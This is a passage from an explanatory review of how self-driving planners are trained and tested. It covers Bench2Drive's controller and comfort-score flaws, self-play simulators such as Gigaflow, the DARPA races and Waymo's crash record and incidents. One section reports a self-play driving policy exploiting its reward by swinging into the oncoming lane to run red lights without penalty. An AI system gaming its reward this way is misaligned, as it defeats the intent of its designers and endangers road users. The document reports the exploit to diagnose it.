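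However, a scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The closed-loop test therefore partly measured similarity to human driving, which is also what the models learned in training. A test that counted only crashes might have shown a weaker connection.

The connection need not hold between families of models. Within one family, a larger model sees the same inputs, learns from the same objective and drives through the same controller, so better predictions are likely to help its driving. A different design might get its low error from a shortcut, such as extending the car's current motion. The following invented figures show what could happen:

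| | Average error | Failed drives |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small model | 0.8 m | 24% |
| Family A, medium model | 0.6 m | 18% |
| Family A, large model | 0.4 m | 12% |
| Family B, small model | 1.0 m | 15% |
| Family B, medium model | 0.8 m | 12% |
| Family B, large model | 0.6 m | 9% |

Within each family, the correlation between error and failures is 1. Across all six models, it is only 0.32, and the model with the smallest error does not drive best. A developer could safely use the error to decide whether to enlarge a model of family A, but not to choose between A and B.

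Wang and colleagues write that Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo demonstrated such a breakdown between designs, but the Waymo team tested only one design. The team does suggest that differences in design, size and training objective may explain why earlier studies found poor agreement.

### When the test controller does the steering

A closed-loop test can still misjudge a planner if the test software does some of the driving. Bench2Drive's standard controller turns a plan into steering by calculating two angles, one towards a point about four metres along the planned path and one towards a target point on the route. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the controller steers towards the route target whenever that needs a smaller angle, or when the car has strayed too far from the plan.

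The rule was intended to steady the car on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some situations it replaced the planner's steering more than half the time. If the planner drifts out of its lane, the controller can bring the car back, which hides the compounding error that a closed-loop test is meant to reveal. The controller can also straighten the wheel when the planner is correctly swerving around an obstacle.

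Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured the effect on a subset of ten routes. For comparison, they added a policy that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the route target.

| Policy | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, planner always steers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | not applicable |
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |

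Under the standard controller, two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, did only slightly better than a car that couldn't see. Once the controller stopped overriding the steering, UniAD completed none of the ten routes successfully, while VAD's score barely changed. The original scores are a poor basis for ranking the two planners because the controller had helped UniAD much more than VAD.

With only ten routes, each contributes at most ten points to the average, so a single route could account for the gap between the sensorless policy and either planner. UniAD's 34-point fall is harder to dismiss, because its score must have dropped on at least four routes.

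The researchers found another fault in how the test gives directions. The route target was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but typically about 65 metres ahead during UniAD's test. As a result, the planner can receive a command to turn at a point where it never received one in training. When the researchers moved the targets closer as well, UniAD's score on the ten routes recovered slightly to 26.06, and VAD's rose to 59.32.

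With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 on the full 220 routes and VAD scored 46.18. Wang and colleagues collected published scores of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD, which rank the two planners in the opposite order. UniAD's score dropped much less here than on the ten routes, although the comparison mixes runs by different research groups.

These corrections would not change the correlation of 0.90, because UniAD was already last of the eight. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested only one other planner from that comparison, SparseDriveV2, which does not use the standard controller. The published scores do not show whether the controller helped any of the other six.

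### A comfort score for standing still

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight systems on all 220 Bench2Drive routes and found a simpler fault in the benchmark's comfort score, which always counts a stationary car as comfortable. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and reports the percentage that are comfortable. A segment passes only if every measurement in it stays within strict limits on acceleration, jerk and turning, as *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes.

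A moving car almost never passed the comfort check, because the code contained several mistakes. It treated measurements taken 20 times a second as if they were taken 10 times a second, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates looked about 57 times too large. The resulting comfort score was close to the percentage of time the car stood still, and the two had a correlation of 0.97.

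| System | Time stationary | Original comfort score | Corrected comfort score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8% | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

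Fixing the mistakes in the code reduced the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary only to 0.66, because a stopped car was still credited with a comfortable segment every second. The researchers then divided each route by distance instead of time, into 100 equal segments, so that a stopped car gained no credit. The correlation fell to 0.06, and VAD dropped from first place to fifth for comfort.

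With the original scores, comfort and driving score also had a correlation of −0.73, which suggested that good driving had to be rough. This was largely because systems that drove badly got stuck, and the time they spent waiting counted as comfortable. With the corrected score, and after allowing for differences in speed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no clear relationship between comfort and driving score, though eight systems are too few to rule out a weak one.

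## Cars as boxes: self-play without cameras

Most of the planners tested on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive learned by copying people or an expert program. Gigaflow, a simulator from a team at Apple, trains a driving policy without recordings or cameras. It uses self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from meeting each other. Programs reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves. In driving, self-play also means that nobody has to write rules for the other cars or collect recordings of them, because the traffic improves along with the policy and reacts to what it does.

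### A world of rectangles

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) represents every road user as a rectangle. The roads come from eight maps of CARLA's simulated towns, which contain 136 km of lanes. Its simulator stretches, skews and flips these maps to make 128 variants. It then places up to 150 road users at random on a map and gives each one a destination and up to three points to pass on the way.

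The policy receives a list of numbers instead of an image. Some describe its own vehicle, such as its speed, steering angle, size and position in the lane. Others give points along the surrounding lanes, each with its distance from the next goal, which is roughly the information a satnav gives. The list also includes road edges, stop lines, traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres. It doesn't include those road users' destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk.

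The reward function has nine terms. It gives 1 point for each goal reached and subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at red, harsh acceleration and similar faults. At the start of each episode, the program draws most of the weights at random, separately for each road user. The penalty for a collision is

α + 0.1v,

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is anywhere between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a crash can cost one driver 1 point, the same as it earns by reaching a goal, and another driver 4 points. Some drivers lose almost nothing by running a red light, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic.

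The policy receives its own weights but not those of other drivers, so it has to cope with careful and reckless drivers without being told which are which. The program also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally unable to see other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, engineers can make the same network drive cautiously by choosing suitable weights.

The researchers limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, later rewards count less, here by a factor of 0.999 for every 0.3-second step. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of everything afterwards by about 3%, but waiting a minute reduces it by 18%, which could make running the light worthwhile. Policies trained with short lights still waited at much longer ones in tests.

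A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The team estimates the cost at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the whole run. Most of the driving is uneventful, so the program discards the roughly 80% of moments that would change the network least. Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. After the equivalent of about 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane still sometimes failed to merge, but after about 90 million km they all merged.

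### Results on other people's benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on several benchmarks without further training. One of the simulators, Waymax, starts from recordings by Waymo's cars.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier system compared |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 driving score | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, closed-loop score with reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |
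| Waymax, scenes where the car left the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

This is good evidence that a policy can learn to handle several kinds of simulated traffic without human examples. The nuPlan result is particularly useful because the policy slightly outscored PDM-Hybrid, the planner that had won the nuPlan challenge, without ever having driven on nuPlan's maps. The CARLA result is less surprising, since the policy had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own towns. In all these tests the policy received the positions of other road users directly, so its Longest6 score is not comparable with those of systems that drive from camera images.

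In the tests on recorded scenes, the other vehicles started where real ones had been, then followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that Dauner and colleagues tested as a planner. The policy therefore dealt with real road layouts and starting positions, but not with people responding to it, although the abstract describes these tests as driving "amidst human drivers".

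### Three million kilometres between incidents

A Gigaflow car drives over 3 million km, on average, before it hits anything or leaves the road. The researchers compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a San Francisco study. The two rates for human drivers differ by a factor of 33, which shows how much a crash rate depends on the place and on what counts as a crash.

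Gigaflow's figure is a rate measured in a world even simpler than the one in which the policy trained. For this test, the researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and the random timing of the lights. They limited each map to 50 vehicles, none longer than 5.5 metres, and started them with some clearance. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three. Each car treated the others as 10 centimetres larger on each side than they were, which gave it a safety margin. Most importantly, every car was a copy of the same policy with the same cautious reward weights, so there were no reckless or inattentive drivers.

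These choices suit one of the team's aims, which was to produce smooth, reliable simulated traffic. But they remove many of the causes of crashes on real roads, so more driving under these conditions could not show the incident rate in any other kind of traffic.

In the same paper, the policy had 187 collisions on Waymax in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each. The researchers watched them all and blamed the policy for only five. They attributed most of the rest to the simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, or to scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. Five avoidable collisions in 98 hours of driving is still one every 20 hours, whereas in self-play the average time between incidents of any kind was 17.5 years. The comparison is rough, because the Waymax scenes probably contain more merging and turning than ordinary driving, and faulty position data contributed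 to some of the five collisions. But a gap of several thousandfold is too large to ignore, and both figures come from simulation.

At such low rates, errors in the simulator also matter. During development, many of the remaining incidents came from coding errors or gaps in the road surface, some less than a millimetre wide. The researchers trained policies, watched the crashes, fixed the bugs and trained again. The fixes were necessary, but a simulator without these accidental hazards also has fewer surprises than a street.

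### A second attempt, in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach, aiming to eventually run a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks, a Deep Sets network and a Transformer, using the open simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map of the city. The Deep Sets network, like Gigaflow's, summarises all nearby vehicles by keeping the largest value of each feature. The Transformer can instead relate each vehicle to the others and to the road.

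| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes in the training maps | 136 km | 436 km | 436 km |
| Network parameters | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Simulated driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Driving score, CARLA test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Driving score, LAV (another CARLA benchmark) | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| Driving score, Longest6 | 92 | 18 | 23 |
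| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.32% | 2.20% |

The study differed from Gigaflow in its map, networks, amount of training and many details of the simulator, so its results do not show that Gigaflow's were wrong. Nobody can tell from the table which difference mattered most. Sisask and colleagues found in early trials that larger networks made little difference, though they suggest trying larger ones with longer training. Their networks had also never driven on CARLA's maps, and sometimes stopped halfway round tight bends though they had enough room to continue.

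Despite its low driving scores, the Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did on the CARLA benchmarks. Across the three benchmarks, it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian. Most of the gap in driving scores came from breaking traffic rules, turning the wrong way and getting stuck. On the CARLA test routes, the Transformer covered 84% of the distance on average, but penalties multiplied its score by an average of 0.41, which is about the effect of two or three red-light violations.

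### Two simulators, two red-light rules

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. The training simulator penalises a car only if its rectangle touches the stop line while the light is red, so these crossings were allowed in training. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. A car that did this at three junctions would score 34 on an otherwise perfect route.

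The other 16%, or about 18 cases, were worse because the Transformer was truly exploiting the reward. In the training simulator, the stop line at a junction runs across only the lane that enters it. The Transformer had learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive past the end of the line and continue through the red light without a penalty. The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. They are puzzled that Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, since as far as they can tell Gigaflow modelled its lights in nearly the same way.

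The two kinds of violation need different remedies. Changing the reward to match CARLA's rule would remove most of the recorded violations, but a car trained that way could still use the oncoming lane. Penalizing the oncoming-lane trick would make the car safer but leave most of the violations. A developer looking only at the violation count would match CARLA's rule first, even though the penalty matters more for safety.

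Stop-sign violations need to be interpreted with the same care. The map of Tartu did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so the reward did not require the car to stop. Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, 62% occurred when the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous failures to stop.

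### A car that responds differently

In PufferDrive's original physics, the policies took sharp bends at speeds impossible in a real car. Sisask and colleagues therefore limited the tyres' grip and varied it from car to car. They also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy received none of these settings as input.

Without the random factors, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. CARLA uses a more complicated model of the car, so the same steering command produces a different turn than in training. A policy trained on one predictable car can rely on each command having exactly the expected effect, but a policy trained on varied cars has to keep correcting as it drives.

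Li and Okhrin's results with small robots suggested that control carries over well from a simulator once perception has been dealt with. The Tartu policies received exact positions, so they had no perception problem, but they still could not control CARLA's cars until their training included this variation. A spread of 10% either way was enough to get them moving, but a real car adds delays, worn tyres and wet roads.

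### Habits that copies do not need

Suppose two cars approach a junction, one on a main road and the other on a side road. "Main road first" and "side road first" both work well, as long as both drivers follow the same custom. In self-play, copies of one policy can settle on either custom. Human drivers have already settled on one, and nothing in self-play leads the policy to choose theirs unless the reward includes it.

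Sisask and colleagues tested this situation 63 times on the map of Tartu, with a copy of the Transformer in each car. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, although the sign required the other car to do so. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the Transformer, its behaviour changed in only one case. It had apparently learned to avoid the other car without using the sign.

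A crash count from self-play would make this policy look perfect. Among people who follow the signs, it could wait on the main road for a driver who was also waiting, or pull out of the side road in front of someone who expected it to stop. It might still react in time, since it can see the other car moving, but testing it against copies of itself cannot show whether it would. Results from CARLA hint at these problems. When the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both sometimes braked and stayed there, and two of its 15 vehicle collisions happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop. The researchers conclude that it relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

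It also didn't treat pedestrians as a good driver would. When a person was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of cases. When the person was already walking, it stopped in only 14%, drove behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. Driving behind someone on a crossing avoids a collision, but most pedestrians would dislike it, and a real one might step back into the car's path.

Some driving customs appeared without being rewarded. In 127 of 128 tests where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane first. Changing lanes first is also the easiest way to make the turn, so it doesn't depend on an agreement with other drivers.

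Gigaflow's driving was partly human-like. On Waymo's test of how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones, Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best system trained on human driving and 0.72 for the recorded drivers. But a policy that kept every road user stationary scored 0.50, so the useful range of the scale is narrow. On the speed component, Gigaflow scored 0.26 and the best system trained on human driving scored 0.43.

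### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to supply the missing habits without writing a reward for each one. They first trained a small imitation policy on human driving from Waymo's recordings. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. During this training, they minimised

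self-play loss + λ × D(human ‖ policy),

where D measures how far the policy's choices differ from the imitation policy's in the same situation, and λ sets how much that matters.

For a choice between braking and going, D is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the imitation policy's probability of braking and q is the new policy's. If p is 80%, a policy that brakes 70% of the time has a D of only 0.03, but one that brakes 20% of the time has a D of 0.83. The training applies this penalty in the situations that the new policy gets into, so a short recording can influence decades of simulated driving.

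Simulating about 63 years of experience took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers then had the policy drive among replayed recordings to approximate human traffic. The table shows the share of drives with each outcome.

| Human driving used | Collisions the policy caused | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
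| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions with recorded drivers by two thirds. For comparison, a system trained by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of drives. The half hour of data barely changed the policy's overall success rate, however, because the car left the road more than twice as often as it did with no human data.

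Like other tests with replayed traffic, this one cannot show how people would react to the car.

### Adding cameras

A real car has to work out where other vehicles are from its camera images. Training by self-play on realistic images would be far too slow, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) split the training into three stages. First, a small policy learned to drive by self-play, using exact positions. Then a larger camera policy practised in a simulator that draws the same world of boxes from the driver's viewpoint, with copies of the policy controlling every vehicle. For each position the copies reached, the small policy supplied the path it would have taken, and the larger policy learned to imitate it. This is DAgger with a program as the expert. Finally, the researchers adapted the image-processing part of the larger policy to real photographs,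 using matched pairs of real and simulated views, and left the planning part unchanged.

The researchers tested the resulting planner in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recordings and scores driving from 0 to 100. They compared it with a planner of the same design that had learned from paths driven by people.

| HUGSIM driving score | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
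|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |
| Trained on human paths | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |

Driving learned among boxes can thus carry over to realistic images, which Gigaflow alone could not show. The advantage over human training is less certain, because it comes almost entirely from the medium scenes, and the self-play version did much worse in the extreme ones. With extra simulated training data, the version trained on human paths averaged 38.1, almost the same as the self-play version. The self-play version completed only half of the route on average, so both planners were still far from handling these streets.

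*DriveZero* (2026) describes a newer camera planner from the carmaker Xiaomi that scored 46.6 on HUGSIM. It also learned from a policy that was given exact positions, instead of from human paths, but by default that policy trained among replayed and rule-driven traffic rather than copies of itself. The higher score shows that a planner can do well on HUGSIM without self-play. It does not show that self-play is unnecessary, because the image processing also differed.

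### Traffic the policy has not met

Xiaomi's engineers tried adding self-play and found little benefit on nuPlan. They think this is because the benchmark's vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so a policy isn't rewarded for negotiating naturally. If they are right, a developer who relied on nuPlan would discard the training that helps most with real drivers.

BehaviorBench, another benchmark, addresses this by testing each policy in eight kinds of traffic, including rule-driven cars, replayed recordings, and cautious, normal and aggressive versions of a learned driver. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses BehaviorBench to test a remedy for self-play policies that have stopped improving. It reports that in most of a well-trained policy's remaining failures, the policy keeps giving way or ends up in a standoff until time runs out, rather than crashing. More practice of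 the same kind repeats these failures.

Their method goes back to an earlier moment in the failed drive and tries again with a different driving style. To choose the moment, it uses the policy's own running estimate of how well things are going. If V_max is the highest recent estimate and V_f is the estimate at the failure, the method restarts from the last saved moment at which the estimate was at least

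V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f),

with ρ between 0 and 1. If the estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, it restarts from the last moment at 0.5 or above. An attempt counts only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road as a result. The method then repeats the attempt with fresh randomness to check that it was not luck, and trains the normal driving style to do the same.

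This extra training used 1 billion simulated steps, after 100 billion steps of ordinary self-play. Wei and colleagues report the best scores on BehaviorBench in all eight kinds of traffic, and improvements in all three driving styles they tested. The benefit extended to other traffic, which is encouraging because the successful attempts all came from self-play. But the eight kinds of traffic are all programs or recordings, and a simulated driver can be aggressive only in ways that its reward allows.

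In Gigaflow, a pedestrian is a very short rectangle that obeys the same equations of motion as a car. Other researchers have added objects and road users that it lacks. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles separate movement, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the simulation company Applied Intuition, adds real street maps, roadworks, crashed cars and people who cross the road away from crossings. It still uses no human driving data, so it makes the streets more realistic but not the customs of the people on them.

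### Public roads

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and say that researchers must transfer such policies to physical cars before making claims about how well they work there. Sisask and colleagues have not yet tested their policy on the streets of Tartu. They consider its collision rate too high and its obedience to traffic rules too inconsistent. The policy also still assumes that the car can see every road user perfectly, including those behind walls.

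Companies may be further along with self-play. Xiaomi's engineers write in *DriveZero* that they use the self-play configuration "for real-world deployment", although the paper's main results come from recordings and simulators. PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, describes in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) how it uses simulated drivers to create difficult traffic, for example by telling 60% of them to change lanes at once. The company says its trucks' driving is "moving beyond human capability" but gives no crash figures to support this.

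PlusAI's system also learns from more than 7 million miles of human driving, and a separate safety program checks each planned path before the truck follows it. A good safety record on the road would therefore not show how safely a policy trained only by self-play could drive.

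## Scaling up in stages: from the DARPA races to robotaxi service areas

The companies that now run driverless cars on public roads began with an easy version of driving and gradually added the parts they had left out. Much of the early work took place in three races organised by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. The vehicles were full-size and used their own sensors on real ground, but DARPA simplified the traffic.

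### Two races through an empty desert

Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. To speed up the research, DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) explains that the course had no moving obstacles and that nobody could drive it beforehand.

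Nobody won the 2004 race, and DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how each vehicle failed. The best one left the course after 7.4 miles and got caught on a bank of earth. Another got stuck on a rock the size of a football, and a third stopped on a steep hill because its software didn't apply enough throttle.

Eight vehicles had completed a 1.4-mile qualifying course earlier that week. A short course can be a poor guide to a long one even if every mile is equally difficult. A vehicle with a 95% chance of getting through each mile will finish 1.4 miles 93% of the time, but it will finish 142 miles less than once in a thousand attempts.

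DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles. 23 vehicles raced and five finished, four of them within the time limit. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took 6 hours 53 minutes. According to DARPA (2006), driving at the speeds set for the course would have taken about six hours. Teams received the route two hours before the start. People had already chosen the path and the maximum speeds, so the software had to keep the vehicle on the track and avoid obstacles.

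The 2005 qualifying course was 2.5 miles long and included a narrow gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked satellite signals, all chosen to resemble the desert route. DARPA reports that results on this course correlated highly with results in the race. This supports using a short course to rank vehicles, at least when it contains the same kinds of difficulty as the long one.

DARPA reported to Congress that the race had shown conclusively that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. Five finishers were enough to prove this, because the claim was only that such driving was possible. The same report warned that future missions would need vehicles that could work close to people in places such as cities, an ability the race had not tested.

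### A town with traffic but no pedestrians

The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, added traffic and took place on the streets of a closed air force base in California. Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck* reports that each vehicle had to complete three 20-mile missions in under six hours while obeying California's driving rules. The vehicles had to merge, park, pass other cars and take turns at four-way stops. DARPA says they shared the streets with each other and with 30 cars driven by professionals. Teams received a map two days before the race and their list of checkpoints five minutes before the start.

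Eleven of the 89 teams that applied reached the final, and six finished. Urmson and colleagues report that three of those six needed some human help. Urmson's team built the winner, a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss, at Carnegie Mellon University with General Motors (GM) and other companies.

Traffic added a difficulty that the desert races could not have revealed. A stopped car may be parked or about to move, and a sensor that measures speed gives the same reading for both. In the race with traffic, Cornell University's vehicle stopped in the road. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's vehicle classed it as a stationary object and drove around it. The Cornell vehicle then started moving again, and the two collided at low speed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007).

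As a partial remedy, Boss's software continued to treat any object it had detected moving as traffic until the object had stayed still for a long time. The software also had rules for recovering from problems, which it used 17 times in the final. Most of these recoveries were too minor for a spectator to notice. But twice the car made a U-turn because the software had wrongly classified its lane as blocked by traffic, and these detours added two miles in total.

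Some of these rules were suitable only because the race left out parts of real driving. If Boss had moved less than a metre in five minutes, it made a small random movement to try to free itself or get a better view. That is reasonable on a closed base, but few people would accept it from a car beside a pedestrian crossing.

Urmson and colleagues list pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic as the main things the Urban Challenge left out. They also say that engineers did not yet know how to validate such a complicated system. Their car, Boss, had driven about 3,000 km by itself in testing and competition. Even if it had never crashed, that distance would have shown only that its crash rate was probably below one per 1,000 km, by the 3/n rule, and human drivers crash far less often than that.

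### Forecasts after the races

The races made driverless cars look close. In January 2008, GM expected to test them by 2015 and have them on the road around 2018, according to Engadget's *GM plans to have driverless cars on the road by 2018* (2008). The New York Sun's *Driverless Cars May Hit the Road Within a Decade* reported that Larry Burns, GM's head of research, thought the technology faced no fundamental obstacle and that people would first use it on highways. The Associated Press' *GM* suggested that the largest obstacles might be regulation and liability.

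Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, called GM's date technically attainable but was not confident it would happen within a decade. Urmson and his colleagues gave no date but wrote in 2009 that the question was "no longer if vehicles will become autonomous but when".

GM's forecast was too optimistic. In 2018, nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision. Waymo, which began as a Google project under Thrun and later Urmson, started charging for rides in the Phoenix suburbs that December, but the cars still had people ready to take over. GM's robotaxi company, Cruise, carried passengers in San Francisco for a time, but GM closed the service in December 2024. Burns's order was also wrong for robotaxis. Waymo started on suburban streets and didn't offer freeway trips to the public until November 2025.

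The military goal of making a third of the combat fleet unmanned by 2015 was not met either. Looking back after ten years, DARPA (2014) described several autonomous vehicles that contractors were still developing for the armed forces.

Carnegie Mellon described the 2007 race as proof that "cars can drive themselves". Boss had proved this at up to 30 mph on a closed base whose streets were already on its map. The forecasts also assumed that the remaining problems, including pedestrians and traffic lights, would take about a decade to solve. The races provided no evidence about how long that would take, because none of them included those problems.

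### Waving someone through

Drivers at a junction often settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, but Boss could do neither. It worked out which car had reached its stop line first, and if no car moved for ten seconds, it acted as if it had priority and crept forward at no more than 5 mph. Urmson conceded to a reporter that "driving is a social activity" and that cars could not yet take part in it (Healey, 2008, *CES*).

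Brooks, the roboticist who objected to testing robots among coloured blocks, developed this point in a 2017 essay about his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. People there cross narrow streets wherever they like. They step out a little, check that the driver has seen them, and keep going only once the car slows. Pedestrians also give way to cars. At busy side streets, those who notice that a driver has waited patiently will stop and wave the car through, repeating the signal if the driver doesn't respond.

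Brooks thought a driverless car would have to give way to everybody, because it can show that it is about to go only by edging forward. People could then hold it up for fun, or unintentionally by chatting on a corner, and the drivers stuck behind it would come to hate it. He expected robotaxis to start in limited parts of large cities where pedestrians mostly cross at the lights.

He was right that driverless cars would start in limited areas. His suggestion that one might wait for hours at a busy crossing now looks too pessimistic, because Waymo's cars have carried paying passengers through crowded parts of San Francisco since 2023. But his description identifies a weakness in the tests. Recordings and simulated pedestrians that follow fixed paths cannot show whether people will wave a driverless car through or tease it.

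### A simplified task with passengers

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including places, speeds and weather, in which its makers intend it to drive. A company might limit its cars to mapped streets in one suburb and take them off the road when it snows. These limits simplify the driving task in actual service, much as a researcher simplifies it in a simulator by leaving out snow.

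Inside the domain, the cars are already doing the job, so their crash rate comes from real driving and doesn't have to be extrapolated from a test. But it covers only the streets and conditions the company chose. Feng Guo, a statistician quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*, calls this a selection bias, because companies pick safe environments for their first deployments.

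Waymo expanded its service area in stages. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of suburban Phoenix in October 2020, and in San Francisco, which is hillier and much more crowded, in June 2024. It added Los Angeles that November, Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and Miami in January 2026. Its commercial fleet had about 2,000 cars by August 2025.

In a study published in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. They calculated Waymo's rate per mile for each kind of crash over 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel. For the human rates, they used police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas and corrected for the many minor crashes that nobody reports. They also weighted the human rates toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This is the reweighting that Pearl and Bareinboim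 describe, with location as the condition.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The company's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, were similar. Imperfect matching alone can't easily explain an advantage this large, even allowing for the company's interest in the result. But the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. The study also excluded freeways, so it can't support claims about the freeway trips Waymo added in November 2025.

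### What a boundary on a map does not keep out

An operator can choose which streets its cars use, but conditions on those streets can change. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

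Waymo said afterwards that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm what it sees. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and the cars waited for answers. The chance of getting stuck at a junction in San Francisco therefore depended on how many others were dark, whereas in the earlier dark-junction example each planner had a fixed chance of failing at each junction. A test with one dark junction and a remote worker free to answer would probably have missed the problem.

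Robotaxis had already failed together in this way. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* how about 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre and caused a traffic jam. A rate per mile treats failures as separate events, so it doesn't reflect that 20 cars stopping together can block an ambulance, which is more serious than the nuisance of 20 stops on different days.

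Some Waymo cars also drove past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus. By early December, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a formal software recall that month, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

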